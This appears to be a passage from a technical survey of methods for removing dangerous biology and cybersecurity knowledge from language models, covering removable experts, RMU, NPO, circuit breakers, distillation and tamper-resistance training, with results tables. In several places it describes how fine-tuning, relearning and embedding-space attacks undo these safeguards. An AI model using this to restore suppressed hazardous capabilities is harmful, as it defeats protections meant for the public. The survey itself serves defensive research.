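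The router needs no joint training either. It scores each expert by taking the dot product of the token's vector and the expert's own vector, called a router row. Each dataset's owner initializes this row to the average of their documents' embeddings, then adjusts it during training. The developer combines the experts by stacking their rows into one router, and can leave out a dataset by deleting its expert and row.

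The researchers tested this with seven datasets, including news, mathematics, code and academic papers. The full model has 37 billion parameters and uses four of its eight experts for each token. Deleting the news expert made the model worse at writing news and hardly affected unrelated tasks. The separation lowers performance somewhat. The four-expert version averaged 47.8 percent on a set of benchmarks. A standard mixture of experts trained jointly on the same data averaged 51.5 percent but needed twice the compute. With equal compute and half the data, the standard model scored 46.3 percent.

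Deleting an expert removes everything the model learned from that owner's dataset, because no other parameter was trained on it. An adapter on a filtered model gives the same guarantee, with the same limit that the model can still learn the subject from other data. The public model, which had trained on text without news articles, scored 76.0 on writing news, against 80.7 for the full model. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the full model 48.5. Leaving out an expert is therefore a strong restriction only if the remaining data does not teach the same capability. To restrict virology this way, the developer would also have to filter it out of the public text and every other owner's data.

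### Unlearning inside one expert

Unlike FlexOlmo, which must be planned before the specialist training, *SEUF* (Zhuang et al., 2024) can be applied to a finished mixture-of-experts model. It calculates an affinity score for how strongly the forget set engages each expert, then applies a post hoc unlearning method only to the highest-scoring expert. It also anchors the router to keep sending the same text to this expert. Otherwise, unlearning could raise the loss by causing the router to send dangerous text to the wrong experts, leaving the knowledge in place.

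The method was tested on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using WMDP and RWKU, a benchmark of real-world knowledge. Choosing the expert by affinity worked better than choosing one at random, and changing experts with higher affinity scores did less harm to the rest of the model. So the experts are a useful guide to where unlearning should act. But this is weak evidence that one expert holds the knowledge. Damaging an expert that processes much of the dangerous text may be enough to spoil the answers, even if the facts are stored in other layers. The released model also still contains the altered expert.

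### Copying experts in order to remove them

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX (Relocating into Removable Experts), a method from Shanghai AI Laboratory that combines removable parts with a finished model. The researchers tested it on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Intern-S2, which both have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, and on Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which has 30 layers with 128 experts per layer. In all three models, each layer uses eight experts for each token and also has a component that processes every token.

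**Copying.** The experts used most on dangerous text tend to be general-purpose ones, so the researchers score each expert by how often the router picks it on forget text minus how often the router picks it on general text. An expert used for 40 percent of forget tokens and 38 percent of general tokens scores only 0.02, while one used for 12 percent and 2 percent scores 0.10. In each layer, REX copies the eight highest-scoring experts and their router rows, then weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. Setting the originals to zero would severely damage general performance, and leaving them at full strength would make it much harder to draw dangerous text toward the copies.

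**Gradient masking.** The model then trains on a mixture of forget text, taken from the papers and articles that accompany WMDP, and educational web pages. The forget text can update only the copied experts, while the web pages can update only the original ones. Both kinds of text update the router, but the attention heads, the embeddings and the components that process every token stay frozen. The training is brief, using 273 million tokens for biology in Qwen3.5 and about 12 million for cybersecurity.

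On general text, REX sets the copies' scores to minus infinity before the router chooses experts, so the original experts must process the text without the copies. SGTM switches off its forget part on retain text for the same reason. Jin and colleagues expect the dangerous knowledge in the original experts to fade because no training text reinforces it.

**Two routing losses.** The bar on general text exists only during this stage, so the router also has to learn the division. The mass loss applies to the average share of routing weight that goes to the copies. On forget text, the model pays a penalty if this share is below 75 percent (65 percent for Gemma 4), and on general text if it is above 2 percent. But an expert can receive little weight and still be among the chosen eight. The rank loss therefore compares the highest-scoring copy, with score *h*, to the original expert in eighth place,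 with score *s*:

rank loss = max(0, 0.1 − (*s* − *h*))

If the eighth original expert scores 1.20 and the highest-scoring copy scores 1.15, the gap and the penalty are both 0.05. The penalty falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.1.

The researchers remove the copies and their router rows from the model but save them. They then clean up the remaining experts in three early layers with RMU, which scrambles the model's internal activity on forget text.

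**Post-training and delivery.** Finally, they reattach the copies and fine-tune the whole model on 250 million tokens of instructions, so that anything it learns about the dangerous subject should go mostly into the copies. Trusted users get this full model, and the public gets a version with the copies deleted again.

### How much the copies learned

In four of the six experiments (all three on cybersecurity, and the one on biology in Qwen3.5), the researchers set the learning rate of the copied experts to zero. The copies therefore kept the weights they had inherited, apart from a little random noise, and forget text trained only the router. The word "relocating" suggests that knowledge moves from the original experts into the copies, but in these runs REX duplicated some of the model's knowledge and was meant to make the rest of the model lose it.

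The routing changed as intended, but not completely. The copies' share of the routing weight on forget text rose from 17–27 percent to 65–76 percent for biology, but reached only 35–47 percent for cybersecurity. The routers mostly sent general text to other experts, but in the Intern-S2 biology model the copies still received 20 percent of the weight, ten times the intended limit.

### What each step removes

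The results before post-training make it possible to separate the effect of deleting the copies from that of RMU. All figures are accuracy on WMDP, where guessing gives 25 percent:

| Model and subject | Original | Copies deleted | Copies deleted, then cleanup | Copies reattached after cleanup | Cleanup only, on the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 80.8% | 41.6% |
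| Intern-S2, biology | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Gemma 4, biology | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 71.0% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 43.2% | 28.2% | 46.5% | 31.8% |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9% | 45.1% | 26.3% | 52.8% | 30.9% |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8% | 48.1% | 29.4% | 38.9% | 30.9% |

For biology in Qwen3.5, the weakening, retraining and deletion together lower accuracy by 20.3 points, from 83.2 to 62.9 percent. The model without the copies still has about two thirds of its original score above chance. Cleanup, which is ordinary unlearning, lowers accuracy by another 30.5 points, or 60 percent of the total reduction. In the other five experiments, cleanup accounts for between 51 and 87 percent of the reduction. Deletion has the least effect in Gemma 4, where it barely changes cybersecurity accuracy.

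Cleanup alone also achieves most of the result. Applied to the original Qwen3.5 with the same settings, it lowers biology to 41.6 percent, so the rest of REX contributes a further 9.2 points. Across all six experiments, the rest of REX contributes between 1.5 and 14.9 points.

The copies do hold something specific to the subject, since deleting the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 hardly changed its biology score. But they account for only part of the gain that makes REX look most successful. Reattaching the copies to the cleaned Qwen3.5 raises its biology score by 48.4 points, from 32.4 to 80.8 percent, and Jin and colleagues conclude that these experts store the knowledge. Before cleanup, the same unchanged copies made a difference of only 18.9 points (81.8 percent with them and 62.9 percent without). The other 29.5 points must come from knowledge that the rest of the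 model could use before cleanup but could not use afterward without the copies.

The copies probably let the model bypass the damaged experts. Cleanup changed experts in three of the 40 layers, and with the copies attached, most of the routing weight on biology text in those layers can go to experts that RMU never altered. Later layers then receive input closer to normal and can use the knowledge they still store. If so, the public model, which lacks the copies, still contains a good deal of suppressed knowledge of dangerous biology.

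Reattachment is still useful for access control, because trusted users get most of the capability back from the same model. It worked less well in Intern-S2, where the full model's biology score fell from 79.4 percent before cleanup to 61.9 percent after it, so RMU had also harmed the version meant for trusted users.

Deleting the copies mostly preserved general performance, changing the general benchmarks by a median of 0.6 points across models before and after post-training. In the worst case, deleting the cybersecurity copies from Gemma 4 lowered its score on a test of school mathematics from 63.1 to 53.6 percent. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the original Qwen3.5 scored 82.4 percent and the cleaned public version without biology scored 77.2 percent, mostly because of losses in neighbouring subjects. Cleanup alone lowered the score to 81.8 percent.

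Jin and colleagues also removed parts of the method to find out which ones mattered, using biology in Intern-S2 and measuring accuracy after deletion but before cleanup:

| Version of the method | WMDP biology |
|---|---|
| Full method | 64.3% |
| Without barring the copies on general text | 65.9% |
| Without the routing losses | 70.2% |
| Gradient masking only | 68.4% |

Together, the additions to gradient masking improve removal by 4.1 points. Barring the copies helps when combined with the routing losses but makes the result slightly worse without them. The researchers used the same random seed throughout, so it is unclear how well the smaller differences would hold up if the experiments were repeated.

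### Moving knowledge and localizing it from the start

Gradient masking works better during pretraining, because the retained parameters have not yet learned virology. In a finished model, the same masks prevent the original experts from learning more virology but do not erase what they have already learned. Training on general text overwrites some of that knowledge by chance, while training on ordinary biology may help preserve it. Knowledge in the frozen attention heads does not change.

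The two approaches are hard to compare numerically because Roland and colleagues measured prediction loss in smaller models, while the REX results come from a multiple-choice test. More training might have separated the knowledge further, especially in cybersecurity, where the forget set is small. But accuracy in the Qwen3.5 experiment was still 62.9 percent after deletion, so the experiment is poor evidence that a developer can move a dangerous subject out of a finished model. It better supports the claim that a developer can move some of the subject and suppress much of the rest.

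REX may still be worth using because it needs only a few hundred million tokens of training, far less than a new pretraining run. The copies may also be more useful during later training than at the moment of deletion. A model that has only gone through RMU has to store whatever it learns next in the weights that will be released, whereas with REX, dangerous material can be stored in the copies instead.

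## Unlearning a finished model

RMU, which REX uses to clean up the experts that remain after deletion, is one of several methods that change a finished model's weights without adding or deleting any part of it. These methods can address dangers discovered late, and they also work on models that someone else trained. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, propose that companies make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge just before deploying it. A company can keep the original model for vetted users.

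Unlearning also requires little labeling or computation. The developer has to label only a sample of what should be removed and what should be kept, which in Lee and colleagues' experiments came to less than 0.01 percent of the pretraining data. Jin and colleagues ran each method they tested on eight graphics processors, for 2,142 training steps on biology and at most 230 on cybersecurity.

Most of these methods minimize a loss with two terms:

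L = L(forget) + α L(retain)

The first term falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the second stays low if the model still works normally on the retain set. The weight α sets how much the second term counts.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

Gradient ascent has no retain term and needs only a forget set. It puts a minus sign in front of the ordinary loss, so each training step makes the forget text less likely:

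L(forget) = −(−log *p*) = log *p*

Gradient ascent runs training backward to lower *p*, the probability the model gives to the text it should forget, but log *p* has no lower limit, so the method has no natural endpoint. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the result catastrophic collapse. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tried to make it forget some of them. When they used gradient ascent to remove two authors, the model came closest at the sixth step to one retrained without those authors, then rapidly got worse. Stopping early would help, but the right moment varied from task to task without a clear pattern.

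A model with three parameters is enough to show the problem. Parameter *u* affects only the answer to a dangerous question, *v* affects only the answer to a harmless one, and *s* affects both. The score *z* is *u* + *s* for the dangerous question and *v* + *s* for the harmless one, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). All three parameters start at 1, so both scores are 2 and both probabilities are about 88 percent.

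With a learning rate of 0.5, each step of gradient ascent lowers *u* and *s* by 0.5 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of the correct dangerous answer. As *p* approaches zero, the step grows to nearly 0.5 and stays there, even though the model has almost nothing left to unlearn. Because *s* keeps falling, the probability of the harmless answer also falls, reaching 2 percent after 20 steps.

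Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set. In the example, this raises *v* and *s* by 0.5α × (1 − *q*) each, where *q* is the probability of the correct harmless answer. Late in the process, ascent lowers the harmless score by 0.5 per step and the retain term raises it by α(1 − *q*). These balance when

*q* = 1 − 1/(2α)

The harmless answer settles at 50 percent with α = 1 and at 90 percent with α = 5. The retain term therefore prevents total collapse, but some damage remains and the parameters keep drifting.

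### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed negative preference optimization (NPO) to make the push fade. It compares the model's current probability *p* for a forget example with the original model's probability *p*₀:

L(forget) = (2/β) log(1 + (*p*/*p*₀)^β)

This loss cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

W = 2*p*^β / (*p*^β + *p*₀^β)

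W starts at 1 and shrinks as the model forgets. The setting β controls how soon this happens. When *p* has fallen to a hundredth of *p*₀, W is 0.02 with β = 1 but still 0.77 with β = 0.1. In the three-parameter example, with β = 1 and no retain term, the two methods compare as follows:

| Steps | Gradient ascent, dangerous answer | Gradient ascent, harmless answer | NPO, dangerous answer | NPO, harmless answer |
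|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.007% | 2% | 6% | 41% |
| 100 | about 0% | about 0% | 0.5% | 16% |

NPO does harm much more slowly than gradient ascent, but it follows the same path. At step 13, gradient ascent also puts about 6 percent on the dangerous answer and 42 percent on the harmless one. A bounded loss works best with a retain term, because its push against the harmless answer fades, which lets the retain term restore that answer almost completely.

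Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple classifier. Its parameters move away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. On TOFU, NPO with a retain term was the only method that made a model convincingly forget 10 percent of the authors while keeping it useful. That model gave fluent but wrong answers about them, whereas models trained to answer "I don't know" sometimes gave that answer to common-knowledge questions too. Surprisingly, a moderate retain weight also improved forgetting, perhaps because it preserved the ordinary form of an answer, so that NPO changed only the facts.

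TOFU is an easy test in one respect, because the model learned about the authors in a short fine-tuning run on the same kind of questions. A model learns virology from many documents in different forms, so lowering the probability of some of their sentences may not affect its answer to a question worded differently. When NPO fails on such subjects, it is usually because it removes too little.

### Maximizing entropy

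Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the right token but does not control where that probability goes. As *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) notes, it may simply move to a close synonym. Entropy maximization, or MaxEnt, instead trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all *K* tokens in its vocabulary. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024) derives the forget term as the distance between the model's prediction P and a uniform one:

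L(forget) = log *K* − H(P)

H is the entropy, which is highest when every token is equally likely. The loss therefore lies between 0 and log *K*, or about 11.5 for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. *Multi-Objective Reference-Aligned Machine Unlearning* (2026) says these limits make training stable.

MaxEnt needs only text to forget and text to retain. In Lee and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, it cut accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3 percent and left addition and subtraction at 80 percent. RMU did worse at both removal and retention, leaving multiplication and division at 6.8 percent and addition and subtraction at 62 percent.

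MaxEnt trains the model toward a uniform prediction, but even an oracle model would predict a verb after "the virus". The training therefore damages language that the oracle would handle well, and this damage can spread to neighbouring subjects. MaxEnt also acts only on outputs, and a model can match an oracle's outputs and still keep the capability.

### RMU and circuit breaking

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, changes the vectors inside the network. Let *h* be a token's vector at a chosen layer, *h*₀ the same vector in the original model, *r* a fixed random direction, and *c* a large number. RMU minimizes

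L = ‖*h* − *cr*‖² on forget text + α‖*h* − *h*₀‖² on retain text

Later layers then receive a meaningless signal when the text is about the dangerous subject and a nearly normal one otherwise. The updates usually affect only three layers, so the method needs little memory. But *c* and α are hard to set. Jin and colleagues used *c* = 300 and α = 634 for Qwen3.5, but *c* = 1,200 and α = 4.45 for Gemma 4.

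Li and colleagues first published a forerunner, CUT, which took its direction from the difference between prompts that called the model a novice in a subject and prompts that called it an expert. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, from 65.5 to 29.3 percent on WMDP, while Zephyr's score on the broad MMLU test fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. But performance on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. The retain set was general Wikipedia text, which did not show the method which parts of biology to keep. Li and colleagues had collected harmless biology papers to use instead, but found that CUT worked better without them, since similar text could re-teach what the model was supposed to lose. They did not try to unlearn chemistry because they doubted that the benefit would justify the damage.

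They also trained simple classifiers to predict the answers from the model's internal activity, and these did only slightly better than chance. This is weak evidence of removal, because the method had already scrambled the activity the classifiers used. The test could not show what the unchanged layers might do with a normal signal, such as the one that the reattached experts in REX probably restored.

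Circuit breaking drops the random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, train small adapters to make the new vector perpendicular to the old one:

L(forget) = max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀))

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, so the loss starts at 1, and training stops turning *h* away from *h*₀ once the loss reaches 0. This avoids the search for a good *c*. The retain term again keeps *h* close to *h*₀.

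A model that refuses a harmful request never produces the activity that the method is supposed to disrupt, so Zou and colleagues delete the requests from the forget set and train on the harmful answers alone. They also add examples of refusals to the retain set. Across ten kinds of test, mostly attacks, the method reduced Llama 3 8B's compliance with harmful requests from 38.1 to 3.8 percent, with almost no loss of general ability. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) then reported an attack that broke the defence every time by changing the numerical vectors that represent the prompt, which requires access to the weights. Like RMU, the method prevents the model from using its knowledge normally but may leave most of that knowledge in place.

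### Nine methods on three current models

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine post hoc methods on the same three mixture-of-experts models. Besides gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, they tested five newer ones:

- **SimNPO** drops NPO's comparison with the original model.
- **WGA** and **SatImp** are forms of gradient ascent that push less on tokens the model already predicts badly.
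- **CEU** trains the model toward its own predictions with the correct token taken out.
- **PDU** flattens the predictions, much like MaxEnt, and automatically adjusts the weight of the retain term to keep the retain loss below a set limit.

The table gives WMDP accuracy before any further fine-tuning. Parentheses mark a collapsed model, which Jin and colleagues define as one that scores less than half its original score on any of four general benchmarks.

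| Method | Retain term | Qwen3.5, biology | Intern-S2, biology | Gemma 4, biology | Qwen3.5, cyber | Intern-S2, cyber | Gemma 4, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 | 57.6 | 58.9 | 50.8 |
| Gradient ascent | No | (25.0) | (24.7) | (24.7) | (34.7) | (24.6) | (43.6) |
| CEU | No | (81.2) | (70.2) | (75.1) | (37.8) | (44.8) | (26.6) |
| WGA | No | 80.9 | (74.0) | (66.3) | (32.2) | (37.6) | (26.3) |
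| SatImp | No | 80.4 | (73.8) | (61.6) | (32.8) | (37.6) | (28.2) |
| Gradient difference | Yes | 81.0 | 66.9 | 28.6 | (36.9) | (31.0) | (27.3) |
| NPO | Yes | 76.4 | 76.9 | 65.0 | 41.9 | 41.4 | 44.1 |
| SimNPO | Yes | 76.4 | 74.6 | 64.3 | 42.5 | 47.5 | 26.8 |
| PDU | Yes | 47.8 | 54.8 | 69.4 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 25.1 |
| RMU | Yes | 44.1 | 37.4 | 29.2 | 27.5 | 35.7 | 26.8 |

The methods without a retain term collapsed in 22 of 24 runs, while those with one collapsed in only 3 of 30. All three of those collapses occurred with gradient difference, whose forget term is unbounded. This fits the three-parameter example. The WGA and SatImp results also suggest that shrinking the forget gradient as the model forgets is not enough by itself to prevent collapse.

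Among the models that had not collapsed, RMU had the lowest score in three settings, PDU in two and gradient difference in one. RMU was the most consistent, but it left Qwen3.5 at 44.1 percent on biology, well above chance. NPO never caused a collapse, but it barely lowered the biology scores of Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2. These rankings depend partly on tuning, since RMU and PDU were tuned for each model and most of the other methods were not.

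Some damage also falls short of the definition of collapse. Gradient difference gave Gemma 4 its lowest biology score, but it cut the model's score on school mathematics from 71.4 to 40.5 percent, just above the threshold for collapse. After unlearning cybersecurity with the same method, Qwen3.5 still scored 78.6 percent on MMLU but zero in mathematics, so a developer who checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed the collapse. MMLU only requires the model to choose among four options, whereas the mathematics test requires it to write out a solution.

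### Finding the knowledge first

If a developer knew where a finished model stores its knowledge of virology, unlearning could change only those weights. Many methods try to find them. In causal tracing, researchers disrupt the model's activity, then restore one component at a time to see which ones bring back the right answer. Other methods use gradients to score each weight or connection. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) traces 50 examples of the knowledge to be removed to ten MLP layers and edits about 3.2 percent of the parameters.

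A component can matter for an answer without being the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing was a poor guide to which layer would give the best edit. It also points out that a successful edit at the location causal tracing identifies does not show that the location was necessary, or better than any other. One possible reason for the poor guidance is that causal tracing picks out components that carry a fact to the output as well as those that look it up. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) therefore targets the lookup components, on the theory that if the model still looks up a fact, an attacker could find another way to extract it.

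*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) has more encouraging results. It used a Llama model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and an oracle model that had not, and copied a single vector from the first into the second partway through a prediction. The oracle alone predicted 61 percent of the answer tokens about those authors, but with a vector from a late enough layer it predicted all of them. The earliest layer that worked varied widely between inputs, but methods such as RMU use the same layer for every input.

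TULIP estimates the right layer for each input and removes the answer from the vector at that layer. When the task was to forget 10 percent of the authors, its forget quality on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.72, compared with 0.16 for the next best method. A value above 0.05 means that a statistical test could not distinguish the model from the oracle. On a smaller Llama model, another method did better on the same task. The experiment locates where an answer has formed, which may be some distance from the weights that store the fact.

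Researchers normally don't know where a model stores the knowledge, so they can only compare one method's estimate with another's. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location themselves. They continued the pretraining of models with one billion and seven billion parameters on text that included personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Using masks like those in gradient routing, they let each group's details change only its own randomly chosen 5 percent of the eligible parameters. They then tested existing methods on unlearning three groups while keeping the other three.

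The methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but most of their changes missed the parameters that held the details. When Boglioni and colleagues restricted a simple gradient-based method to the correct parameters, it erased the details thoroughly, and attacks designed to recover them had little success. This is the strongest evidence that location matters. But the test disadvantages methods that look for whole layers or neurons, because the chosen parameters were scattered at random. It also shows only that knowing the location helps when training has confined the knowledge there, which ordinary training does not do.

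How a model organizes its knowledge may therefore matter more than how well a developer searches it. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that kept the knowledge to be removed more separate from the knowledge to be retained lost less of the latter.

### Redirection for Erasing Memory

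Another approach is to create a new location in the model and draw the unwanted material into it. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers trained on partly corrupted data, such as mislabeled images, when the developer has found only some of the bad examples. Retraining without the known bad examples does not solve the problem, because the model learns the same errors from the undiscovered ones.

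REM first adds new, randomly initialized neurons to the finished model. It then applies NPO to the original neurons until they fail on the known bad images, which also damages the model's general performance. To repair this damage, it trains the enlarged model on all the data, good and bad. Each image uses all the original neurons and a random selection of the new ones, except that the known bad images all share one selection. These shared neurons learn the corruption, and they can also learn it from bad images that nobody has found. Finally, the developer deletes the new neurons.

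Schoepf and colleagues tested three kinds of corruption and varied the share of bad examples that were known, from 10 to 100 percent. On average, REM restored the correct label for 81 percent of the corrupted images, compared with 54 percent for retraining without the known bad examples and 65 percent for NPO alone. With REM, accuracy on clean images was about 90 percent, the same as with retraining.

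The tests used small images in ten classes, so they provide little evidence about removing virology from a language model. REM also depends on its second step, unlearning. Schoepf and colleagues explain that a trained network keeps using neurons that already hold the relevant information, so the new neurons take over only after unlearning has cleared the old ones. They chose NPO for that step, but in Jin and colleagues' comparison, NPO left Qwen3.5 with most of its dangerous biology knowledge.

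## Making unlearning harder to undo

Most post hoc methods try to make a model give the outputs it would have given if it had never seen the forget data. Lee and colleagues tested whether complete success at this would also prevent relearning. They took a model with the unwanted capability and trained it to copy the outputs of an oracle, a model that had never seen the forget data. This shows the best result that training on outputs could achieve, but it is not a practical method, because a developer who had an oracle could release it instead.

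### Copying an oracle's outputs

One setting used the small model trained on English and Korean and its English-only oracle. The other used a 300-million-parameter model that had learned all four arithmetic operations from equations and word problems mixed with English web text. Its oracle was trained on more web text in place of multiplication and division.

They copied the oracle by distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. If P(*k*) is the teacher's probability for token *k* and Q(*k*) is the student's, the loss is:

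KL = Σₖ P(*k*) log(P(*k*) / Q(*k*))

In each setting, the oracle taught two students, one that started from the model with the unwanted capability and one that started from random weights. Both trained on forget text as well as retain text, so they also copied the oracle's poor predictions of Korean or multiplication. The loss, which is zero when a student's predictions are identical to the oracle's, approached zero for both.

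Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned the students and the oracle on forget data for 500 steps at each of ten learning rates. In the language setting, each attack used about 8 million tokens. The student that started from the trained model relearned the capability much faster than the oracle, while the student that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

The students had the same teacher and nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from their starting weights. Distillation changed the first student's behaviour without erasing everything stored in its weights. Training a finished model with a better output-based loss is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, since matching the oracle's outputs almost perfectly did not. The experiment used very small models and capabilities that were common in their training data (Korean was half of the language data),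 so distillation might leave less of any rarer knowledge in the weights.

### Distilling into a new model

The second student's results suggest a practical method called unlearn-and-distill. The developer applies an ordinary unlearning method to the finished model, then uses that model as the teacher for a new student model that starts with random weights. The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not acquire knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects those outputs.

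Lee and colleagues tested distillation after unlearning with gradient difference, MaxEnt and RMU. In the language setting, 100 steps of MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, but on English only from 4.94 to 4.99. Models that had only been through unlearning relearned quickly, while their distilled students relearned much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as the oracle. RMU gave the weakest result in arithmetic, where it had also done worst at separating the two kinds of problem, and a teacher that still shows some of the unwanted capability can pass it on to its student.

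The drawback is that distilling into random weights means training a whole model again. UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces this cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) θ(unlearned) + αβN

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a new model, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the old model to replace. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.050 with a noise value of 0.030 becomes 0.4 × 0.050 + 0.06 × 0.030, or about 0.022. The undamaged unlearned model then serves as the teacher for the damaged copy, which trains until it recovers at least 95 percent of the teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the pretraining data once.

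More damage to the weights made relearning slower but took longer to repair. In the language setting, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even an α of 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of at least 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights alone also worked. At its strongest, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80 percent of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

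The compute figure is based on the number of training steps. Each distillation step also needs a forward pass through the teacher, which adds about a third to the compute if the teacher is the same size. With equal batch sizes, UNDO would use 80 to 107 percent as much compute as retraining, so the saving in labels is more certain than the saving in compute. The developer has also already used compute to train the original model.

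UNDO was less successful on WMDP. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 2B, a public model trained on 2 trillion tokens, but could distill on only 300 million, 0.015 percent as many. With so little distillation, they had to keep α at 0.25, and MMLU still fell from about 55 to 49 percent. At α = 0.6, the setting they used in the smaller models, it fell to 25 percent, the score expected from random guessing. UNDO slowed relearning of both biology and cybersecurity, but other methods achieved a similar balance between robustness and general performance. Lee and colleagues attribute these results to the short distillation and expect a company with the original data to do better. That is plausible, since the small models needed 20 to 35 percent of their pretraining data to recover from α = 0.6, but nobody has shown it on a model of this size.

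### Training against a simulated attacker

Distillation takes a lot of compute because it rebuilds much of the network. Several methods that use less compute are meant to make the existing weights harder to fine-tune. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which includes fine-tuning attacks in training.

TAR starts from a model that has already gone through ordinary unlearning. At each step, it copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on dangerous text, as an attacker would. It then measures how well the attack worked and changes the original weights so that the same attack would work less well. The loss is:

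L = λ₁ · (average over attacks of L(tamper) at attack(θ)) + λ₂ · L(retain) at θ

Calculating exactly how a change to the original weights would affect the result of an attack requires too much compute. TAR therefore takes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

The choice of L(tamper) matters. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried to maximize the attacker's prediction loss, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few steps, but the attacker then recovered quickly. Maximizing the entropy of the attacked model's predictions instead eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. The finished models resisted attacks of hundreds of steps. On average, they did far better than models with 12 other safeguards when tested against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack.

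An adversary needs only one attack that works, and an average across attacks can hide it. Lee and colleagues point out that a few of the attacks in the original tests fully restored the knowledge. They also failed to find settings for TAR that kept their own models useful. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests whether fine-tuning makes models produce harmful answers, included a variant of TAR. Against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2 percent harmful data, tuning the defence lowered the harmfulness score of a Llama 3 8B model from 0.39 to 0.22. No defence in the benchmark withstood the full-strength attacks. These results concern refusals more than missing knowledge, but they fit O'Brien and colleagues' finding that a few hundred steps are enough to undo existing tamper-resistance methods.

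### Flat minima

Another group of methods tries to make unlearning less sensitive to small changes in the weights. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), NPO leaves a model at a sharp minimum of the unlearning loss, so the small changes made by a relearning attack are enough to reverse it. If the loss near a minimum rises by ½*k*δ² when a weight moves by δ, a move of 0.1 raises it by 0.5 when the curvature *k* is 100 but by only 0.005 when *k* is 1. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for the flatter kind of minimum by training against the worst small change ε to the weights:

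minimize over θ: max(‖ε‖ ≤ ρ) L(forget) at θ + ε, plus α L(retain) at θ

This takes less compute than TAR because it replaces a simulated attack with one small change. But fine-tuning can move the weights well beyond the radius ρ, and in Lee and colleagues' small models SAM lost much of its effect when the attack grew to 500 steps. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, also found that SAM helped inconsistently and often reduced general performance.

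*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method that uses the related idea of plateau regions and has better results so far. After NPO, the Zephyr model scored 26 percent on WMDP biology, and three passes of relearning raised this to 51 percent. With the new method added, the score stayed at 26 percent. In a test with 60 relearning examples, the score rose to 63 percent with NPO alone, nearly the original model's score, and to 36 percent with the combination. Sixty examples is a very small attack, however, and it still partly reversed the combination's unlearning.

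### Changing the minor components

Fine-tuning may undo unlearning so easily because both change the same features. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attack. Forgetting mostly survived if it occurred before the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 percent. The attack could usually reverse later forgetting. A plausible reason is that late unlearning damages features the model also needs for ordinary text, and fine-tuning soon repairs them. The CIR method therefore removes the most common patterns from the activations and gradients before it calculates each update.

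Xiao and colleagues studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation in the model's activity on forget text. Unlearning mainly changed these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90 percent of the change. In a simplified mathematical model, they derive the share that an attack recovers along component *k*:

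recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−*c* σₖ² T)

Here σₖ² is the variance along that component, T is the number of attack steps, and *c* is a constant. An attack that recovers 95 percent of the change along one component recovers only about 3 percent along a component with a hundredth of the variance.

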